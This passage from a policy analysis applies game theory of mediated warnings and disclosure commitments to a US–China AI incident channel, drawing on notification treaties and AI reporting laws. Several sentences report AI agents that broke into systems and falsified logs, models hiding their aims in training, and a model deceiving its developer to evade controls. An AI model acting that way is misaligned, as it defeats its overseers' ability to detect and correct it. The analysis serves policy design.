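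Now suppose the callers can raise the alarm only by sending a messenger, who gets lost half the time. If the messenger arrives, the receiver disconnects 80 systems. If nobody arrives, the odds are two to one that the hazard is minor rather than that the messenger got lost, so the receiver's best response is to disconnect 40. Callers who know the hazard is minor now stay silent, because 40 is only 15 short of what they want, while a successful lie would overshoot by 25. The receiver's average squared error falls from 900 to 600.

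The lost messengers do some harm, because half of the serious hazards get a response of 40 instead of 80. But silence no longer proves that the hazard is minor, so the receiver takes some precautions even when no warning arrives. This gives a sender that wants a strong response less reason to exaggerate a minor hazard.

A more reliable messenger is better, up to a point. If he gets lost only one time in five, silence brings a response of 30, and the average squared error is 300. Callers who know the hazard is minor are then just willing to stay silent, and they would start to lie again if he were any more reliable. This leaves no room for misjudging their motives, because callers who wanted 36 extra systems instead of 35 would lie. A messenger who gets lost half the time keeps callers honest until they want more than 40.

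The example also requires that the callers have no other way to reach the receiver. Callers with a serious hazard to report would want to send several messengers. If they could send three, at least one would get through seven times in eight, so the receiver would again take silence as a sign of a minor hazard, and callers would benefit from lying.

### How much the best mediator can add

Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, worked out the best possible rule for a mediator in the standard model. The receiver is free to ignore the recommendation, so the rule must make following it worthwhile. They prove that with a bias of b, no mediator can reduce the receiver's expected loss below

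b(1 − b)/3

and that some rule achieves this whenever b is no more than 1/2. With a larger bias, no mediator can help at all. Since b = r/(2s), a mediator can get some information through as long as the rivalry gain is less than the shared stake. A single direct message stops working at half that gain.

| Bias b | Expected loss with one direct message | Expected loss with the best mediator | Reduction |
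|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 3% |
| 0.125 | 0.036 | 0.036 | None |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.053 | 12% |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.070 | 16% |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.080 | 4% |

The mediator helps most at a bias of 0.25, where direct talk stops conveying information. Even there, the receiver's typical error falls only from about 29 systems to 25. At a bias of 0.3, it falls to about 26.

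With a bias of 0.3, the callers tell the mediator how many of the 100 systems are in danger. If the number is below about 13, the mediator recommends disconnecting 30. If it is higher, the mediator usually recommends 57, but 13.5% of the time it recommends 30. The receiver therefore can't rule out a serious hazard when the recommendation is 30, and disconnecting 30 is its best response. Callers who know that 10 systems are in danger want 40 offline, and 30 is closer to that than 57, so they report honestly. Without the randomness, the receiver would disconnect only about 7 systems after a report of a minor hazard, and the callers would exaggerate.

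Andreas Blume, Oliver Board and Kohei Kawamura had proposed this kind of rule in *Noisy Talk* (2007), without a mediator and without showing that it was the best possible. In their version, the sender's message goes over a faulty line that sometimes replaces it with a random number, and the receiver can't tell a replacement from a real message. At a bias of 0.3, the sender could use one exact number to report a serious hazard and any other number to report a minor one. A random replacement would almost never match the number for a serious hazard, so the receiver would treat it like a report of a minor one.

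Randomness is essential in this model. As Goltsman and colleagues point out, a mediator that only relayed or shortened the sender's report would add nothing, because the sender could do either without a mediator.

Rivals can sometimes produce the noise without a mediator. When the bias is no more than 1/8, two rounds of direct talk do as well as the best mediator. In the first round, the sender says whether the severity is above some threshold. At the same time, the two sides exchange random numbers, which together work like a coin toss neither side controls. If the severity is above the threshold, the toss determines whether the sender may say anything more precise. When the bias is between 1/8 and 1/2, no conversation with a fixed number of rounds can match the mediator. A different two-round conversation is still better than babbling up to a bias of about 0.35.

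The receiver would gain far more by committing in advance to a rule for responding to the sender. The best such rule lets the sender choose any precaution up to a ceiling of 1 − b. With a bias of 0.1, the callers could switch off as many as 90 systems, and the receiver's expected loss would be 0.009, compared with 0.030 with a mediator. But a government is unlikely to let a rival decide how many of its computers to switch off.

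The mediator's value also depends on how the sender's bias varies with severity. In *The art of brevity*, Alonso and Rantakari (2022) study senders that agree with the receiver about the best response at some severity and disagree more as severity moves away from that point in either direction. For a class of such cases, they prove that one direct message does as well as any mediator could. The earlier example of a government that plays down small accidents but wants help with large ones may be close to this. Mediation looks more useful for a sender that would exaggerate every hazard by about the same amount.

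### When the mediator's own wishes matter

Andrew Kydd, in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), argues that a mediator that only wants peace has no credibility when it advises one side to give way. Many diplomats and scholars, by contrast, think a mediator should be impartial.

In Kydd's model, a state must decide how much to concede to an opponent that may or may not be willing to fight. A mediator has its own imperfect information about the opponent. In Kydd's illustrations, when this information suggests that the opponent probably won't fight and the mediator says so, the state concedes less and the chance of conflict is 20%. If the mediator lies and says that the opponent probably will fight, the state concedes more and the chance of conflict is about 3%. A mediator that cares only about peace therefore gives the same warning whatever its information, and the state learns nothing from it.

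A mediator will be honest only if it shares the listening state's wish to keep what is in dispute. With the same numerical values, and if conflict would hurt the mediator and the state equally, the mediator must care about the terms at least 78% as much as the state does, but no more than about 138% as much. If it cared more, it would urge the state to stand firm even against an opponent that was likely to fight.

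Kydd illustrates the argument with two cases. In 1982 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri didn't believe it, and Haig later admitted that his sympathies had been with Britain. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade, where, according to Russian officials, Moscow warned Slobodan Milošević to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously. Milošević, whom Russia had supported, accepted NATO's terms. The contrast fits the argument, but NATO had also been bombing Milošević's forces for more than two months, which may have persuaded him more than the Russian warning did.

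The same problem could affect a body that vouches for hazard warnings. Suppose governments blame an international safety agency for every accident it fails to predict, but never for a needless shutdown. The agency then has a reason to endorse every alarm, so its endorsement gives the receiver little information. An agency that also suffers when the receiver overreacts is easier to believe, for the same reason as a sender with a large shared stake.

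Kydd's model and Goltsman and colleagues' model don't contradict each other, because their mediators do different jobs. Kydd's mediator has its own evidence and decides what to say after seeing it, so its preferences matter. The mediator in Goltsman and colleagues' model has no evidence and follows a rule that it can't change once it has heard the report, so its preferences don't matter as long as everybody is sure it will keep to the rule.

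That condition is hard to meet. With a bias of 0.3, a mediator that wanted the right number of systems offline would never muffle a serious report once it had heard one. The callers and the receiver would both expect this, so a recommendation of 30 would no longer hide any serious hazards, and the scheme would collapse into babbling. Kydd objects similarly to earlier models in which the mediator must sometimes allow a conflict it could have prevented. He thinks no real mediator between states could credibly promise to do that.

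### Confidential talks between two states

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, study a mediator that makes this promise. Two states dispute a prize that war would partly destroy, and each knows only its own strength. The mediator meets each state separately, keeps what it hears confidential, and then either proposes a division of the prize or walks out, in which case the states go to war.

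Take the version that later became an experiment. The prize is worth 100, war shrinks it to 70, and each state is equally likely to be strong or weak. In a war a strong state takes all 70 from a weak one, while equals get 35 each. The best mediator follows this rule:

| What the states report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50 each |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70 for the strong state and 30 for the weak one, five times in eight; otherwise 50 each |
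| Both strong | Proposes 50 each half the time; otherwise walks out |

A strong state that knew its opponent was weak would refuse 50, because it could get 70 by fighting. But a strong state offered 50 can't tell whether its opponent is weak. If both states reported honestly, there is a 57% chance that the opponent is strong too, and fighting is then worth 50 on average, the same as the offer. A weak state also gains nothing on average by lying, since it can expect 43.75 whether it reports honestly or claims to be strong. Claiming to be strong might win it 70, but might also make the mediator walk out and leave it with nothing.

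Under this rule the states avoid war 87.5% of the time, compared with at most 80% if they revealed their strength to each other directly. The mediator improves the odds by keeping reports confidential, so a weak state can admit its weakness without the opponent always finding out. The mediator prevents as many wars as an arbitrator who could enforce a settlement. Hörner and colleagues add that the gain may vanish if the mediator can't commit to walking out. They also accept that some bias may help when a mediator has independent information to pass on, so their result is compatible with Kydd's.

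Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay were less optimistic. In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (2010), they found that shuttle diplomacy, in which a mediator travels between the two sides, could do no better than direct talks. Hörner and colleagues trace the disagreement to what each state is hiding. In Fey and Ramsay's model, each state conceals how costly war would be for itself, which doesn't affect what its opponent would win by fighting. A state's strength affects both sides, so a mediator can improve on direct talks by concealing it. The severity of a hazard also matters directly to both sides, so Fey and Ramsay's result doesn't rule out useful mediated warnings. It applies better to disputes over how much each government would suffer from a slowdown.

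### More honesty but no more peace

In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) tested this kind of mediation on 144 people, mostly students. Each person played some rounds with direct messages and others with a computer mediator whose rule they could always see. In half the sessions, players had an even chance of being strong, as in the example above. In the other half, the chance was one in three, and at those odds a mediator following the best rule never hides an opponent's report.

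| Chance of being strong | How players communicated | Weak players who admitted it | Pairs that avoided conflict | Best result in theory with a mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Directly | 31% | 57% | – |
| 1/2 | Through the computer | 57% | 55% | 87.5% |
| 1/3 | Directly | 30% | 49% | – |
| 1/3 | Through the computer | 64% | 46% | 77.8% |

Weak players were much more willing to admit weakness to the computer than to an opponent. But conflict was just as common either way, and the small differences between the two methods could easily be due to chance.

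One of the three explanations Casella and colleagues give is that the same rule allows many equilibria, some with far more lying and conflict than others. Another is that the best equilibrium is fragile when the mediator hides what the opponent said. Even if everyone is honest, a strong player offered 50 has no reason to prefer it to fighting, and once a few players lie, fighting becomes the better choice. Strong players who had reported honestly rejected more than a third of offers of 50.

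The third explanation is that mistakes cost the players very little. More than 90% of strong players and nearly two-thirds of weak ones earned within 5% of what they could have earned by responding perfectly to the other players. Together, these small mistakes caused a lot of conflict, and they help explain why the computer did no better in the sessions where it hid nothing. In those sessions, many strong players pretended to be weak and then rejected the offer. This cost them nothing if the opponent was weak, but it ruined agreements that honesty would have produced.

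In further rounds, other participants mediated without a published rule. Weak players were more honest than in direct talks but less so than with the computer, and only 50% and 40% of pairs avoided conflict. These mediators were untrained and had no reputation to protect, so the result is weak evidence about how professional diplomats would perform.

The experiment gives reason to doubt finely tuned rules. Casella and colleagues suggest that a less ambitious rule, which gives people a definite reason to cooperate, might do better. In the lost messenger example, that means allowing more noise than the calculation requires. If he gets lost one time in four instead of one in five, the average squared error rises from 300 to 360, but callers who want slightly more than expected still have a reason to be honest.

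An experiment by Blume, Lai and Lim (2019) more closely resembles a hazard warning, because only the sender has private information. As Casella and colleagues describe it, a mediator that garbled messages made senders more truthful and improved payoffs moderately, though by less than theory predicted.

### Who could mediate AI warnings

A mediator between Washington and Beijing would need to understand the reports it received, keep them confidential, and follow a rule that both governments trusted it to follow. The ratings below are judgements, since nobody has tried such an arrangement.

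| Candidate | Confidentiality | Competence | Credible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third state, such as Switzerland or Singapore | Good if few officials know, though both rivals may spy on it | Needs outside experts | Fair, but weak if its own networks are in danger |
| A UN body | Doubtful, because it answers to many governments | Depends on whom it can hire | Formal mandate possible, but members may press it to make exceptions |
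| A national AI institute, such as Britain's AISI | Good towards the public, poor towards its own government | Good | Poor if one rival sees it as the other's ally |
| An independent evaluator, such as METR | Fair, though a court or government may demand its records | Good | Fair, but it depends on AI companies' goodwill |
| A computer program that both sides have inspected | Good unless somebody breaks in | Needs only a clear scale | Good, because it can't change its mind |

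The most familiar choice of mediator is a third state. Switzerland has carried messages between Washington and Tehran for decades, which shows that enemies will trust a go-between with sensitive messages. But a promise to deliver messages accurately is much easier to keep than a promise to sometimes blur them. A Swiss official who learned that an AI agent was spreading through hospital networks would have a reason to break the second promise, because Swiss hospitals could be at risk too.

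UN bodies have the broadest membership, but they depend on their members for information and access, as the World Health Organization did in early 2020. The United States and China, both permanent members of the Security Council, could put pressure on an official who followed the rule when doing so hurt their interests.

Technical institutes know the most about AI, but their expertise brings back Kydd's problem. An institute that can judge whether a report is plausible will form its own opinion and may want to act on it. It then becomes an adviser with evidence, and each government will ask whose side it is on. The institute could do more good by helping to write the severity scale beforehand and letting someone else handle the reports.

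A computer program comes closest to the mediator in the models because it would have no reputation, career or hospitals to protect. Both governments could inspect the code and watch engineers install it on a machine in a neutral country. But each side would have to trust the machine's random numbers, and relying on a networked computer would be risky in an AI emergency. If the hazard is an agent that breaks into systems and falsifies logs, it might target the program.

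### Why noise may be unacceptable in an emergency

Under the rule for a bias of 0.3, the mediator understates about one serious report in seven. If 90 systems are in danger and the callers say so, there is about a one-in-seven chance that the receiver disconnects only 30, fewer than the 50 it would have disconnected without any call. When the receiver hears "30", there is a 47% chance that the callers reported something worse. The rule still reduces the average loss, but if hospitals failed on a night when the mediator understated the danger, a minister would have to explain why the government had agreed to the rule, and the mediator would have to explain why it had withheld what it knew.

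The average may be misleading because the model treats loss as the square of the error. If a response of 30 would let the agent spread beyond control, one weakened warning could do more damage than years of slightly better responses would prevent.

Senders would probably try to get around the mediator. A government facing a serious hazard could telephone its rival directly, use the incident channel or make a public announcement. If it did this only in serious cases, its rival could infer from silence on those channels that a hazard was minor. To prevent this, both governments would have to give up their other ways of warning each other, which would be reckless.

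An intermediary also adds delay. Stafford Cripps took 16 days to pass on Churchill's message to Stalin. A program could relay a message in seconds, but officials with an hour or two might still lose part of that time working out whether to take a figure such as "30" literally.

Deliberate noise is easier to accept in routine exchanges. Two governments could each give a monthly count of minor AI incidents to a mediator, who could publish the total. Each government could find the other's count by subtracting its own, so the mediator would have to add or subtract a small random number, but an error of two or three incidents in a month would hurt nobody.

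A mediator can also protect secrets without randomness when both sides have something to report. Goltsman and colleagues note that withholding information can be useful in that case, because the mediator may need both reports to know what to withhold. For example, each government could tell the mediator privately whether its developers had seen models hide their aims in training, and the mediator could make an announcement only if both said yes. Neither government would then have to admit the problem alone. A government could falsely say yes to find out about its rival, but an announcement would also lead the rival to believe that the lying government had the problem.

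## Committing in advance to disclosure rules

A mediator is useful only if it keeps to its rule after hearing the report. The sender can also commit to a rule, by fixing what it will disclose before it knows how serious any hazard is. In the basic model, this helps far more than the best mediator does. Both the sender and its rival gain, even though the sender gives up the chance to exaggerate.

### Why a sender would give up its discretion

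Suppose the callers' government commits to a disclosure rule before any agent escapes. It could promise to reveal the exact severity, to say nothing, or to call every hazard grave. The receiver knows the rule and allows for it, so under any rule the receiver's precautions still average 50 systems and the rivalry gain still averages r/2, as they did without a promise.

The sender's expected payoff under any rule is

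r/2 − s × (the receiver's expected loss)

No rule changes the first part, so the sender's best rule is the one that minimizes the receiver's loss, which is full disclosure. The shared stake in the table is 1.

| What the sender does | Receiver's expected loss | Sender's payoff, bias 0.1 | Sender's payoff, bias 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing useful | 0.083 | 0.017 | 0.217 |
| Talks at its own discretion | 0.031 at bias 0.1, 0.083 at bias 0.3 | 0.069 | 0.217 |
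| Reports whenever severity exceeds 0.5 | 0.021 | 0.079 | 0.279 |
| Always discloses the exact severity | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Once a hazard appears, a sender that has promised to tell the truth is tempted to exaggerate at almost every severity. With a bias of 0.1, it wants ten more systems offline than the truth will bring, and it would gain 0.01 by overstating the danger by ten if the receiver believed it. The promise still leaves the sender better off by 0.031 on average than talking at its own discretion, because the receiver will believe only coarse grades of severity from a sender that is free to exaggerate.

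The same holds for a government that fears blame and wants a muted response. With a rivalry gain of −0.2, its expected payoff is −0.1 under full disclosure and −0.131 when it chooses what to disclose. A rival that knows the government hides accidents will suspect them even when there are none.

The result depends on the receiver fully accounting for the sender's motive. In the experiment by Thaler and colleagues, receivers knew the sender's motive but corrected for it too little. A government whose rival makes the same mistake can benefit from keeping its discretion over what to disclose, and will have less reason to commit to a rule.

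### A duty to report above a threshold

No government will promise a rival the exact severity of every hazard. A simpler promise is to report whenever the severity exceeds 0.5 and at no other time. The receiver then disconnects 75 systems after a report and 25 after silence. Each message covers half the scale, so the expected loss is

2 × 0.5³/12 = 0.021

and the typical error is about 14 systems. This single threshold removes three-quarters of the loss under babbling. The figure is also the same whatever the sender's bias, as long as the duty binds, so the rule adds most where talk has failed.

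Diplomats tend to set thresholds high because both sides dislike admitting hazards. If the duty to disclose began only at a severity of 0.9, the loss would be 0.061. Silence could then mean anything from no danger to a hazard that justified disconnecting 90 systems, and the receiver would have to disconnect 45 in every case. At a bias of 0.1, ordinary talk without a treaty produces a smaller loss.

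### When the sender writes the rule to suit itself

Economists call the study of such commitments *Bayesian persuasion*, after a 2011 article of that title by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. In their main example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report whatever the investigation finds. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing exactly how the investigation works.

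This prosecutor commits to a rule that misleads, which seems to contradict the case for full disclosure. The two cases differ because the judge can only convict or acquit, whereas the receiver in the basic model can disconnect any number of systems.

Suppose the receiver in the hospital case could only disconnect the hospitals, at $10 million a day, or do nothing and lose $30 million if the danger was real. It would disconnect whenever it thought the danger at least one-third likely. If ten evenings in 100 were dangerous, a sender that wanted the hospitals offline would promise to call on all ten and on 20 harmless evenings. The danger would then be real on a third of the evenings it called, so the receiver would disconnect on all 30. This would cost the receiver $300 million, the same as never disconnecting, compared with $100 million under full disclosure.

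A binding disclosure rule therefore doesn't guarantee honest warnings, and a receiver should ask who drafted it. Two rivals negotiating a rule have some protection against this, because each will sometimes be the sender and sometimes the receiver.

People respond to commitment, though less than theory predicts. Guillaume Fréchette, Alessandro Lizzeri and Jacopo Perego tested this in *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (2022). A receiver had to guess the colour of a ball that was red one time in three, and the sender earned money only if the receiver guessed red. The sender chose a reporting rule, then learned the colour and could revise the message. Depending on the version of the experiment, there was a 20%, 80% or 100% chance that the original rule applied regardless of any revision.

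The theory predicts that stronger commitment makes messages more informative when senders can lie. It predicts the opposite when messages must be true but senders can withhold them, because a sender without commitment has to reveal good news or look as if it is hiding something. The subjects' behavior changed in the predicted direction in both cases. But some senders behaved as if commitment made no difference, and when lying was possible they revealed less than the theory predicts. Even under full commitment, where both versions should have been equally informative, receivers learned more from messages that had to be true.

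The software in the laboratory enforced the rule perfectly. Governments have nothing like it.

### If nobody can see a broken rule

The main objection is that the receiver can't verify compliance with a rule about unverifiable hazards. If Beijing can't tell how severe an American incident was, it can't tell whether Washington should have reported it. If the sender can break the rule undetected, the rule is only an agreed scale for cheap talk. As shown earlier, such a scale shifts as the sender exaggerates, and at a bias of 0.25 or more, communication ends in babbling.

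The model can be used to calculate the penalty and detection rate needed to enforce the duty. At a severity of 0.5, disconnecting 25 systems and disconnecting 75 are equally wrong. A false report at that severity therefore takes 50 extra systems offline without making the response any less appropriate, which is worth r/2 to the sender. This is the most the sender can gain by lying, so the rule holds if the penalty for a breach, multiplied by the chance of discovery, is greater than r/2. If the rival discovers one breach in five, the penalty must exceed 2.5r. If it never discovers any, no penalty is large enough. More grades would help, because a lie would then change the response less. With four equal grades, a report one grade too high takes only 25 more systems offline, and the necessary penalty halves.

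Silence is harder to detect than a false report. A sender that wants to cause alarm breaks the rule by reporting hazards below the threshold, and the receiver's technicians can later examine the claims in each false report. A sender that wants calm breaks it by not reporting, which leaves them nothing to examine. Governments that caused an accident mostly want calm, so a duty to notify has to deter silence.

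| Remedy | How a breach comes to light | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers based on observable facts | The rival or a third party sees the trigger | Dangers with no outward sign |
| Automatic reports | A report is missing, or doesn't match later evidence | Anything the sensors don't measure |
| Duties on firms | Staff, victims or courts expose the firm | The government may keep the firm's report to itself |
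| Outside auditors | The auditor compares the records with the reports | Secret programs, and auditors who need the firm's goodwill |

In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a disclosure rule with a trigger both could observe. Each promised at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile from land or a submarine, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. Both sides could detect launches with their own satellites and radars, so an unannounced launch would have been obvious within minutes. A rule for AI could likewise require disclosure of an event the receiver will probably detect eventually, such as an AI agent's entry into the receiver's computers, without referring to severity.

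The stations that monitor the ban on nuclear tests automatically send seismic and radiation readings to Vienna, where staff share them with member states. After an explosion at a Russian naval test site in August 2019, several Russian radiation stations stopped transmitting within days. The gap in the data attracted attention even though Moscow had not admitted anything through the network, whereas an official who decides not to telephone leaves no such gap.

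AI companies could do something similar with their logs. Each day, a company could give both governments a cryptographic *hash*, a short string of characters calculated from that day's records. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, but records altered later would no longer match it. An investigator could then trust old logs more, although a hash can't show that the logs were complete or accurate when it was calculated. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified logs as they went, so a hash of those logs would have matched the false entries.

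Requiring firms to disclose hazards helps because firms find it harder than ministries to keep secrets. Employees resign, victims complain, and another company's disclosure can prompt a search, as happened in July. Outside auditors can look for problems nobody has reported, but METR's terms for working at OpenAI show how much this depends on the company's consent. Neither disclosure duties on firms nor outside audits would reach a military laboratory.

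These remedies can make a disclosure rule credible for agents that enter outside systems and for code that spreads. They do little for an unreleased model with a dangerous capability or for signs of deception in training, unless a government accepts auditors that its rival trusts.

### Two notification treaties

After reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded early on April 26, 1986, the Soviet government said nothing to its neighbours. Workers at a Swedish nuclear power station detected the fallout on April 28, and Moscow issued a short statement that evening. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

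The convention applies when an accident has released radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could cross a border and matter for another state's radiological safety. The state where the accident happened must then notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. That state judges whether the release could matter abroad, and the text sets no radiation threshold or deadline in hours.

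The duty to notify is more credible than its wording suggests, because detectors in other countries can pick up radiation. But detection has limits. In the autumn of 2017, stations across Europe measured a cloud of radioactive ruthenium-106. A large group of scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied that any accident had happened there. Russia could also have argued that it had no duty to notify anyone, because the levels in Europe were too low to endanger health.

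The International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization's members revised in 2005, leave less to a government's choice of words. Their decision instrument is a flow chart. A single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new subtype of human influenza always requires notification. For other events, health officials answer four questions:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
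2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A country that answers yes to at least two of the questions must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. The WHO may also act on reports from other sources, and if it asks a country about such a report, the country must give a first reply within 24 hours.

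The short list of diseases resembles the threshold duty in the model, because a laboratory result triggers it and other laboratories can repeat the test. The four questions are looser because a government decides how to answer them, and the notification deadline starts to run only when it has finished its assessment, a weakness that mattered in the first weeks of COVID-19. Answering the fourth question also reminds officials of a reason to stay quiet. A country that expects trade restrictions is supposed to count them in favour of notifying, although notifying might provoke them.

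| Agreement | Trigger | Deadline | Sender's discretion | Can others see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launch notification, 1988 | A planned launch | At least 24 hours before | Almost none | Yes, within minutes |
| Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | A release that could matter across a border | "Forthwith" | Judges whether it matters abroad | Often, from radiation |
| International Health Regulations, 2005 | Four listed diseases, or two yeses out of four | 24 hours after assessment | Answers the questions and decides when it has assessed | Often, but usually after the disease has spread |

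The three agreements suggest that governments accept more precise disclosure rules for events that others can easily observe. They accepted a strict rule for launches, which they could not have hidden anyway, and kept the most discretion over events they could hide for a while. If AI incidents follow the same pattern, negotiators will find it easiest to agree on duties to disclose incidents that rivals would detect anyway, which add the least information.

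### What governments themselves get to know

Even a government that keeps its promise perfectly can't pass on what its companies haven't told it. Suppose the sender learns of only 60% of hazards, whatever their severity, and reports every one it knows to be above 0.5. Silence could then mean either that the hazard is slight or that the government never heard about it, so the receiver should disconnect 39 systems after silence instead of 25. The expected loss rises from 0.021 to 0.057, or to 0.032 if the government learns of 90% of hazards. The rule also becomes harder to enforce, because the receiver can't tell whether a silent government broke its promise or didn't know about the hazard.

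No US federal law fills this gap, as Lee and Hedlin point out, but some states have acted. The table compares the main duties on AI developers with China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents.

| Rule | What a firm must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or in the urgent cases another suitable authority |
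| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents at large developers | 72 hours | The state |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days in the code of practice | The EU's AI Office |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules, in force since November 2025 | Harm to networks or data above graded thresholds | One hour for critical infrastructure, four for most other operators | Regulators, and in some cases the police |

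The California law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The intrusion at Medicare injured nobody and probably fell outside all of these categories. The attack on Hugging Face might have qualified as deception, but a lawyer could dispute that past the 15-day reporting deadline.

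Deception in training is also on the California list, although it would fall outside the channel that Karson and Koh propose. California officials could therefore know about a danger that the US government has no arrangement for reporting to China. The state office may forward reports to the federal government but doesn't have to.

The European duty applies to a wider range of incidents. The voluntary code that details it gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself. The duty covers American models sold in Europe, so European officials may learn of an American incident before the White House does.

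China's deadlines are much shorter, and its thresholds are mostly matters of fact, such as how many people's data leaked or how much money was lost. Rules from 2021 also require suppliers of network products to report any security flaw they discover to the industry ministry within two days. Beijing is therefore likely to learn quickly about software flaws, one of the emergencies where a government may prefer to keep the knowledge for its own use. But both sets of rules concern networks and products, so they fit less well when an agent attacks computers abroad without harming its developer's network. In that case, neither government can be sure that its own companies will tell it in time.

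### The US–China incident channel so far

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and later that year the two presidents affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

The present channel began with a proposal that Scott Bessent described in New York on September 20, 2026, after a weekend of talks with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. Bessent called it a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Chinese state media said only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI" (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*).

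The presidents agreed within a week, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the sentence each government published. The White House said the countries had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese version is almost the same but uses "AI incidents".

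The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" and kept to its own. That disagreement was harmless. The word "incident" will matter far more, because it determines who has to disclose what, and neither text defines it.

In a speech on November 10, Bessent gave more detail, describing a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents and an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. The word "serious" was not in the September texts, and it suggests a high threshold for alerts. He had earlier mentioned protocols for AI agents that nobody can control and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's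 *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

Six days after the speech, the line was still not working. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cites people who told Reuters that the two governments had so far relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) adds that both sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" in the relationship as a whole. Bessent afterwards announced an understanding on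 military AI, but it was not in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. By late November, neither government appeared to have published a threshold, a deadline or an opening date for the incident channel.

Unlike the older treaties, the channel therefore contains no commitment yet. Each government can still decide whether to call, when, and about what. The channel lets them talk faster, which has some value but doesn't make a warning more believable.

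It is still unclear whether an incident would mean a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and "who sits at each end". The investor Stephen Wu raised both questions in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

The health regulations offer a usable model for deciding what must be disclosed. They list a few events that must always be reported and provide questions for assessing the rest. A list for AI could start with two events that the receiver can usually confirm within days: an AI agent from one country entering computer systems in the other, and harmful code from an AI system spreading across the border. The sender could have 24 hours to report from the moment its government learned of the event. Both governments would then need domestic rules requiring companies to notify them within hours, since allowing companies 15 days would make the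 24-hour deadline meaningless. A government that concealed such an event would run a real risk that the victims discovered it first. Neither government could enforce a binding duty to disclose hidden capabilities or signs of deception, so it might be better to leave those to voluntary warnings.

In Geneva in 2024, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. China's foreign ministry led the other side, with support from the science, planning, internet and industry agencies, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* and Asia Society. In 2026, Bessent and He, who also negotiate tariffs, have done most of the visible work. Both have the authority to get an answer quickly. But the receiver may suspect that a warning from a trade negotiator is part of the bargaining, particularly in a week when new chip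 restrictions come out. In the model, this raises the rivalry gain that the receiver has to allow for.

A permanent desk of technical officials on each side would avoid some of that. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue that borrows from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. They conclude from such precedents that U.S.-China talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some use in them. Regular meetings would also let each side ask about incidents the other did not call about. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, but the fate of the Geneva talks is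 a reason to put the rule in writing and to staff the line with officials who will stay on after an election.

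## The disputed early warnings about COVID-19, taken step by step

The International Health Regulations were already in force when doctors in Wuhan, China, began treating patients in December 2019 for an unexplained pneumonia, later identified as COVID-19. Over the next month, officials in Wuhan, Beijing and Taiwan and at the WHO made statements about the disease that their listeners couldn't fully check. A short email from Taiwan later became the subject of a bitter dispute.

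### Who told whom what

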